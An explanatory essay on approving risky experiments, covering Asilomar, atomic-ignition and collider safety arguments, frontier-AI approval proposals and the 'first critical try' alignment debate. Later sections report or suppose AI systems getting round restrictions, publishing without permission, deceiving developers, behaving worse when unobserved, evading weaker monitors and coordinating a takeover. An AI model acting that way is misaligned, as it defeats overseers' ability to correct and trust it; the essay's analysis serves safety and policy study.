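The most persuasive reply is that the nurse already accepts danger from traffic. Nobody asks for her consent before a learner driver turns into her street. If the test car and its safety driver are no more dangerous than the cars around them, it is hard to see why they need her consent when other drivers don't.

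This comparison works well for a fleet with a long record but badly for a new one, because the team doesn't yet know how dangerous its car is. It also depends on people having accepted ordinary traffic. Many of them drive, and so impose on others roughly the risk that others impose on them, but the nurse and children don't drive.

A calculation shows another weakness. Suppose 100 test cars each drive 100 miles a day in a city of a million people, and they kill people at ten times the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In a year the fleet drives 3.65 million miles and causes 0.4 deaths on average. Each resident's risk goes up by about 1 in 2.5 million, less than half a percent of the 1 in 9,000 risk they already face. Each resident could reasonably consider that increase too small to care about. But the programme would still kill someone about every two and a half years, at ten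 times the human rate per mile.

People asked individually for consent don't see this total, so they might approve the trial too easily even if their consent were perfect. A council or regulator can look at the whole programme and ask why it needs cars that dangerous. That seems a good reason to want collective approval even where individual consent is possible.

### Asilomar

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards, and as far as anyone knows, researchers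 complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the paused experiments. Nobody could calculate the risk, since nothing had gone wrong yet. They sorted experiments by estimated risk into four groups (minimal, low, moderate and high) and matched each with a level of containment. Minimal-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench. High-risk experiments needed a laboratory with airlocks and lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air leaked in rather than out. They advised against some experiments altogether for the time being, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

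The meeting recommended a second barrier inside the first, which was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. For one class of these bacteria, the US National Institutes of Health's 1976 guidelines allowed no more than about 1 in 100 million to survive an escape. This barrier would still work if someone left a door open, so it was less likely than a second door to fail at the same time as the walls.

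Regulators relaxed many of the rules over the following years as the evidence grew, and nobody is known to have fallen ill because recombinant DNA escaped. The precautions may have worked, or most of the experiments may have been harmless all along. Either way, the pause held up the restricted experiments for less than a year before the meeting, which seems a small delay given a hazard that nobody could then estimate.

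Critics said the scientists at Asilomar had asked too narrow a question. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, so participants discussed how to do the experiments safely but said little about who wanted them or why. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Forty years later, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued for this reason in *CRISPR Democracy* that people should stop treating Asilomar as a model.

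The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in under four days. But the criticism seems right about who should answer the wider question. The delivery robot's engineers are well placed to judge whether it will hit a child, but they have no special knowledge of whether the residents want robots on their pavements.

When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier DNA work in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted such research in the city and appointed a board of residents to study it. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. People without scientific training had understood enough to reach a sensible decision.

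### Who should sign?

Each possible approver has a different weakness. The times in the table are rough.

| Approver | Knowledge of the system | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research team | The best | Minutes | Severe, because a refusal costs the team its own results |
| An internal board | Good, if its members do similar work | Days | The members and the team have the same employer |
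| An outside reviewer | Depends on how much the company reveals | Weeks | The reviewer may want more fees or further access |
| A regulator | Often thin when the technology is new | Months | No stake in the results, but exposed to politics and lobbying |

The team knows the most about its experiment but has the worst incentives, so it makes sense to let it propose the experiment's risk class and let someone else overrule it. Under the FDA's rules for medical devices, for example, the sponsor explains in writing why a device isn't a significant risk, and both the review board and the FDA can disagree.

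For an ordinary trial, the team's own approval should be enough, because the team will repair any damage. When a high-consequence trial endangers only informed volunteers, approval by a board with outside members seems adequate, since the volunteers can still refuse. When it endangers strangers, a public authority should be able to block it, because strangers have no other way to refuse. The philosopher Heather Douglas makes a similar distinction in New Humanist. She leaves journals and conferences to scientists but thinks government sometimes has to limit which methods are acceptable.

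An approval means little unless someone checks it, so a reviewer needs to see the trial as well as the paperwork. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of human embryos, forged his ethical approval. Under the Common Rule, a board may observe the research and suspend it after unexpected serious harm to a subject.

Slow approval also delays trials, but sending only high-consequence trials to the regulator would avoid most of the delay. A company can also save time by showing the regulator its plan while the closed-site trials are still running.

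### Approval for AI training

AI developers have started asking for outside approval, though they disagree about how much power it should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two proposals that appeared eight days apart. OpenAI's proposal has an outside evaluator examine a model without the power to block its deployment, while Anthropic's lets the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

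Both deal mainly with deployment. But the agents in the 2026 incidents did their damage during tests and internal research, which a check at release wouldn't cover. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed five principles for laws on the most advanced models, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

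- Companies would assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government body, or a third party that the government approves, would test models and audit companies. The authorities could block release, internal use or training if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's.
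- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and the authorities could extend the wait.
- The authorities could also stop training or deployment if a company's safeguards didn't match its model's abilities.

The waiting period is a hold point that gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

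David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest firms, gets control of the rules that should restrain it. Sacks had made the case at more length in a September statement, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. He argued that if Anthropic and OpenAI think their models are dangerous, they can slow down without anyone's permission. He also objected to replacing product liability with an approval process, and said that METR, a likely evaluator, had ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

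The economic part of the objection is sound. An opinion column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), points out that audits are a fixed cost, which large companies absorb easily. A $5 million audit is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 25% for one that earns $20 million. Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which should spare most small firms, but a small firm that is catching up would still bear the cost.

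The point about liability is weaker now than it was in September, because Amodei's November plan keeps existing civil liability. A company that had followed every rule would still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. The doubt about evaluators is fair whichever organisation does the work, and is a reason for the government to choose and pay them. Anthropic can slow down voluntarily, and to some extent it has, but an approver is needed mostly for companies that won't.

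Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei's proposal for a different reason. He agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all when the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning. Other critics want much more than Amodei offers. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Amodei rejects a ban or a pause, partly because he expects authoritarian states to carry on. The Asilomar scientists had an easier task because few laboratories could do the work and hardly anyone was making money from it yet.

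Officials could also misuse a power to block models. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports Sacks's prediction that they would hold up models over "disinformation" and unwelcome opinions. It also describes a Commerce Department directive in June that barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons. It couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. An approval law with narrow grounds, written reasons and a right of appeal might restrain officials better than the powers they already have.

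### What is already law

Governments and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the Paris Call for AI safety on 9 November 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists their promises. Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and build in ways to interrupt them. The signatories will share warnings of serious incidents and publish evaluation results that aren't sensitive. Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Clarifying responsibility could help outsiders such as Hugging Face. But none of the listed promises would let an outsider stop a trial, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's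 announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

Several bills in the US Congress would let the government intervene in dangerous AI development. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senators from both parties have also been negotiating a power to block the release of unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in court. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

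The AI laws already in force mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company in the United States can therefore start training the most capable AI model yet without anyone else's safety approval, while a hospital there needs the FDA, a review board and the patient to agree before it tries a risky surgical robot on one patient.

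## What if an experiment allows no second attempt?

A regulator that approves a bad trial can usually tighten its rules before the next one. Staging, stopping rules and approval all depend on someone surviving to learn from a failure. A few experiments might leave no survivors. Physicists were the first to check for such a danger by calculation.

### Would a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the first atomic bomb, asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more of them, the reaction would spread round the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this wouldn't happen, and colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory worked through the problem in more detail. The first bomb test took place in July 1945. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes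 the report in which three of the project's scientists summarised the calculations a year later.

The physicists compared the rate at which very hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei reacted whenever they touched, and that all the energy stayed where it was released. Experiments with other particles hitting nitrogen had found reactions only about a sixteenth as likely as the physicists assumed.

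Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that point would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and another process would remove more energy from such a large fireball. The physicists still wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor.

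Bomb designers later got a different calculation badly wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Pessimistic assumptions like those in the ignition calculation protect against errors in the quantities people think to include, so they wouldn't have helped with the lithium contribution that the designers overlooked.

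### Colliders and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible, but mentioned that the collider might make "strangelets". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei don't contain. In the worst case, it would turn every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story.

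Wilczek and three other physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, then reviewed the dangers in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They found that a strangelet could do harm only if strange matter was stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough, those lumps had a negative charge that attracted nuclei, and the collider could make them. They thought each of these conditions unlikely.

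They also had evidence that didn't depend on the theory of strange matter. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator without destroying the Moon.

Another fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹, so the chance that it would cause the first such disaster was at most about

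2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

This is close to the reasoning behind the rule of three, with nature supplying the trials.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was built for higher energies than earlier colliders. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on the Earth equivalent to about 100,000 LHC research programmes. But the comparison isn't exact, because anything a cosmic ray creates moves fast and might pass straight through the planet, whereas a collider's products could be slow enough to stay.

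Ellis and his colleagues therefore looked for places where fast products would also stop. An electrically charged black hole would have stopped inside the Earth. An uncharged one would have stopped inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, because these stars are extremely dense. If it could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, it would have destroyed the star long ago, but astronomers can see many very old white dwarfs and neutron stars. The LHC's scientists also planned to use some of their first heavy-ion collisions to check an assumption behind the strangelet argument.

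The reasons for confidence have changed. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that Wilczek had theoretical grounds for thinking that colliders of the time couldn't make black holes, but that these grounds later weakened. The LHC's defenders first relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, which nobody has observed. In 2008 they added the evidence from dense stars. This newer case is stronger because it doesn't depend on that theory, but the conclusion still deserves a closer look because some of the original reasons for it have weakened.

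### A tiny risk from a fallible argument

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure that an argument contains no mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

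P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw, and if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had put the risk at 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be one in a million.

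The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. One of the papers behind RHIC's safety case, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, reaches its conclusion in about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

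RHIC's safety case had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had survived by luck could study the question. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. By the same reasoning, the LHC's operation since then without disaster is also weaker evidence than it seems.

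The least well-supported number in the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total stays at about one in a billion. A collider's critics and defenders could therefore agree on the formula and still reach estimates of the total risk that differ by a factor of a thousand. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what value to use, but think that anyone who picks a very low one should argue for it. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and its safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%.

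One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. But not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. The risks don't cancel in this way for a machine that creates conditions people have never produced before.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. The LHC's safety case uses several arguments this way. Any black holes it made should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep a charge and stop inside the Earth, and if they do neither, the existence of old dense stars shows that they are harmless. But arguments can share a mistake, just as two safety barriers can share a power supply. Ord and colleagues also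 recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that the experiment is dangerous while another assesses the danger neutrally.

### The first critical try

Many researchers think an AI disaster is fairly likely, whereas a collider disaster would require physics that almost nobody believes in. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this difference to answer the objection that people who worry about AI would have to obey any large enough threat, however improbable.

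Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their book, which argues that by default people would lose control of superhuman AI. Much of their case concerns the problem of aligning such an AI with its developers' intentions. In *AGI Ruin*, published in 2022, Yudkowsky expects developers to face this problem with crude methods "on the first critical try". His argument goes roughly as follows:

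1. Developers will eventually build an AI that could kill or disempower everyone if it tried.
2. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do, because nobody could stop it.
3. Developers can rehearse only with systems that couldn't take over, and these differ in a way that matters. A weak AI gains nothing by rebelling, so its good behaviour doesn't show what a strong one would do. Some faults may also appear only at higher levels of ability.
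4. If the strong AI has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to correct them.
5. Engineers seldom get anything so new and complicated right the first time.

The lack of a second chance doesn't by itself make failure likely. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, observes that sipping from a bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could be poisoned. The argument that failure is likely therefore depends mostly on the claim that rehearsals won't teach developers enough.

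Yudkowsky defends that claim in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* with the example of Mars Observer, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1993 just before it reached Mars. Engineers had experience with earlier probes and could test this one in a vacuum chamber. But the earlier probes were somewhat different, and the chamber didn't reproduce the conditions of an 11-month flight. Fuel vapour probably built up slowly during the flight, and no sensor detected it.

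Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has accused Yudkowsky of slipping from "you must get it right on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything from experiments beforehand". In the comments on *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the question was always whether people can learn enough. That seems the right question, but it makes the dispute quantitative. Another commenter points out that historical examples can't settle how much would carry over from today's AI to a much stronger one.

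### Can earlier systems prepare us?

AI has so far improved in steps, which gives developers many imperfect systems to practise on. Carlsmith notes that the first moon landing succeeded because engineers had learned enough in similar conditions with lower stakes. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* makes the same point about bridges, which engineers don't need to build 100 times to get right.

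Yudkowsky's side answers that even if developers proceed in small steps, one step still has to go from an AI that can't take over to one that can. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a developer finds and fixes the faults in an almost dangerous model, then scales it up. If the old methods fail on the new model, the developer has no chance to repair them.

Gradual progress makes catastrophe much less likely only if people learn from each step. Suppose, for illustration, that one big jump past that line carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Ten small steps with a 2% risk each carry a total risk of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, which is hardly better. But if developers learn enough from each step to halve the risk of the next, the total is only about 4%.

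Developers may be able to learn what they need from earlier systems. The researcher Sam Marks suggests that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, so developers could study the problem while it is still easy to see. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes focusing on catching and fixing misaligned models, even if nobody knows how to align one reliably. Weaker AIs could also monitor stronger ones and help with the research.

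A model that has stopped deceiving people is hard to tell from one that has learned to deceive them better. A helper may also share the faults of the model it is checking, like the Anthropic monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

### Could a failure stay local?

The first critical try, as usually described, requires a single AI that could defeat everyone else. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any AI from reaching that position by spreading power widely and keeping defences strong. If an AI then escaped, it would do damage in some places, but others could contain it and learn from the failure.

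He also sees the weakness in this plan. If only other AIs can restrain a very capable one, they could all take over together by coordinating. They might not even need to coordinate. During a war, for instance, many AIs could each see a chance to seize power, and people might not be able to deal with them all at once. If the same attempts were spread over years, people would have time to recover between them.

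This is a strong reply to the claim that one faulty AI would necessarily be the end. It is weaker if most of the world's AIs are copies of a few models, because every copy of a model shares its faults.

Critics also complain that the argument is old. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, traces most of it to writings from 2005 to 2008, long before today's AI systems. An old argument can still be right, but it should account for what developers have learned since.

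### The case for releasing AI in steps

OpenAI expects to learn about safety largely by releasing its systems. Its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AI as capable as people to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, the only way to prepare would be to treat weak systems as if they were much more dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this iterative deployment and argues that it also gives society time to adapt.

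The company's example of the old approach was GPT-2, a language model that was very weak by today's standards. The company withheld it in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released the full model months later.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the GPT-2 decision, objected to this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes his reply that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared lessons along the way, as it now recommends. He said none of the caution came from expecting a sudden jump. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought the company was treating concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

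Brundage seems right about the burden of proof. GPT-2's harmlessness doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, any more than a safe trip shows a seat belt was useless. Waiting a few months was also a small loss compared with a release nobody could take back. But OpenAI's position is more careful than its account of GPT-2 suggests. It accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it may restrict a model to trusted users or release only the tools the model has made.

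Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. Trager doubted that the changes between OpenAI's models would always be that small.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode that provides evidence for both sides. During limited internal use, a model that could work on its own for very long periods took unwanted actions that the company's evaluations hadn't predicted, including getting round restrictions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were minor.

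OpenAI concludes that iterative deployment works, and in this case it did, revealing faults that no tests written beforehand had found. But the same facts support Yudkowsky's claim that tests miss what matters in a new kind of system. OpenAI could learn from the failures because they were survivable. Even so, the model had published an idea without permission, and OpenAI couldn't retract it because outsiders had already copied it.

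### What evidence would favour each side?

Neither side can wait for the critical try to prove it right, but they expect different things before then.

| What to watch | Favours learning in steps | Favours the first-critical-try argument |
|---|---|---|
| Old safety methods on a stronger model | They work with small changes | They fail suddenly |
| New kinds of bad behaviour | Clumsy forms appear early | They first appear fully developed |
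| A model that believes nobody is watching | It behaves as usual | It behaves worse |
| Weaker AIs as monitors | They catch most faults that testers plant | They miss more with each generation |
| The strongest AI compared with the rest | Others stay close behind | One pulls far ahead |

Researchers could make these tests fairer by writing down their predictions before each new model arrives. Ord and colleagues suggest something similar for other extreme risks. If a theory also predicts how often smaller accidents will happen, researchers can check that prediction first.

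A run of failures would clearly count against learning in steps, but a run of successes would be weaker evidence for it, because a capable AI with bad goals might behave well until it could win. That makes the first-critical-try argument hard to refute, so its supporters ought to say what would satisfy them. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* mentions one candidate, a detailed understanding of how neural networks work. If researchers could read a model's goals directly, they would depend much less on its behaviour.

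### When no safe rehearsal exists

People can always refuse to run the experiment. Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Refusal works best when only one laboratory can do the experiment, as with the LHC. If several companies could build the same AI, one company's refusal may only change who builds it first, so the others have to agree not to build it or governments have to stop them.

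Delaying a trial helps only if it brings useful information, so a team that postpones one should state what it is waiting for, such as a measurement or an outside check of its argument. Otherwise the trial may go ahead a year later with the same unanswered questions.

The collider reviews were convincing because they had indirect evidence from cosmic rays. AI researchers have no comparable record of natural trials of superhuman AI to inspect. They can deliberately train weak models with hidden faults in a sealed environment and see whether other researchers find the faults. This measures how well the detection methods work, but only on faults that somebody thought to plant.

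The most informative choice is usually to shrink the experiment until a failure would be survivable. Developers can run fewer copies of an AI, give it less access, or stop at a lower level of ability. But shrinking an experiment sometimes removes the danger the team wants to study. A small, cool fireball can't ignite the air, so watching one go out doesn't show whether a bigger, hotter one would ignite it. Physicists could still use small experiments to measure how fast nitrogen reacts and how fast hot air loses energy, then estimate from those rates how far conditions were from ignition.

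AI developers need a similar quantity that gives warning before the line is crossed. They could track the share of planted faults that monitors miss as models get stronger. If that share rises, they can stop while they still have control. Developers shouldn't run the experiment if nobody can find a quantity that gives reliable warning and the chance of a flawed safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster is more than the people at risk would accept.
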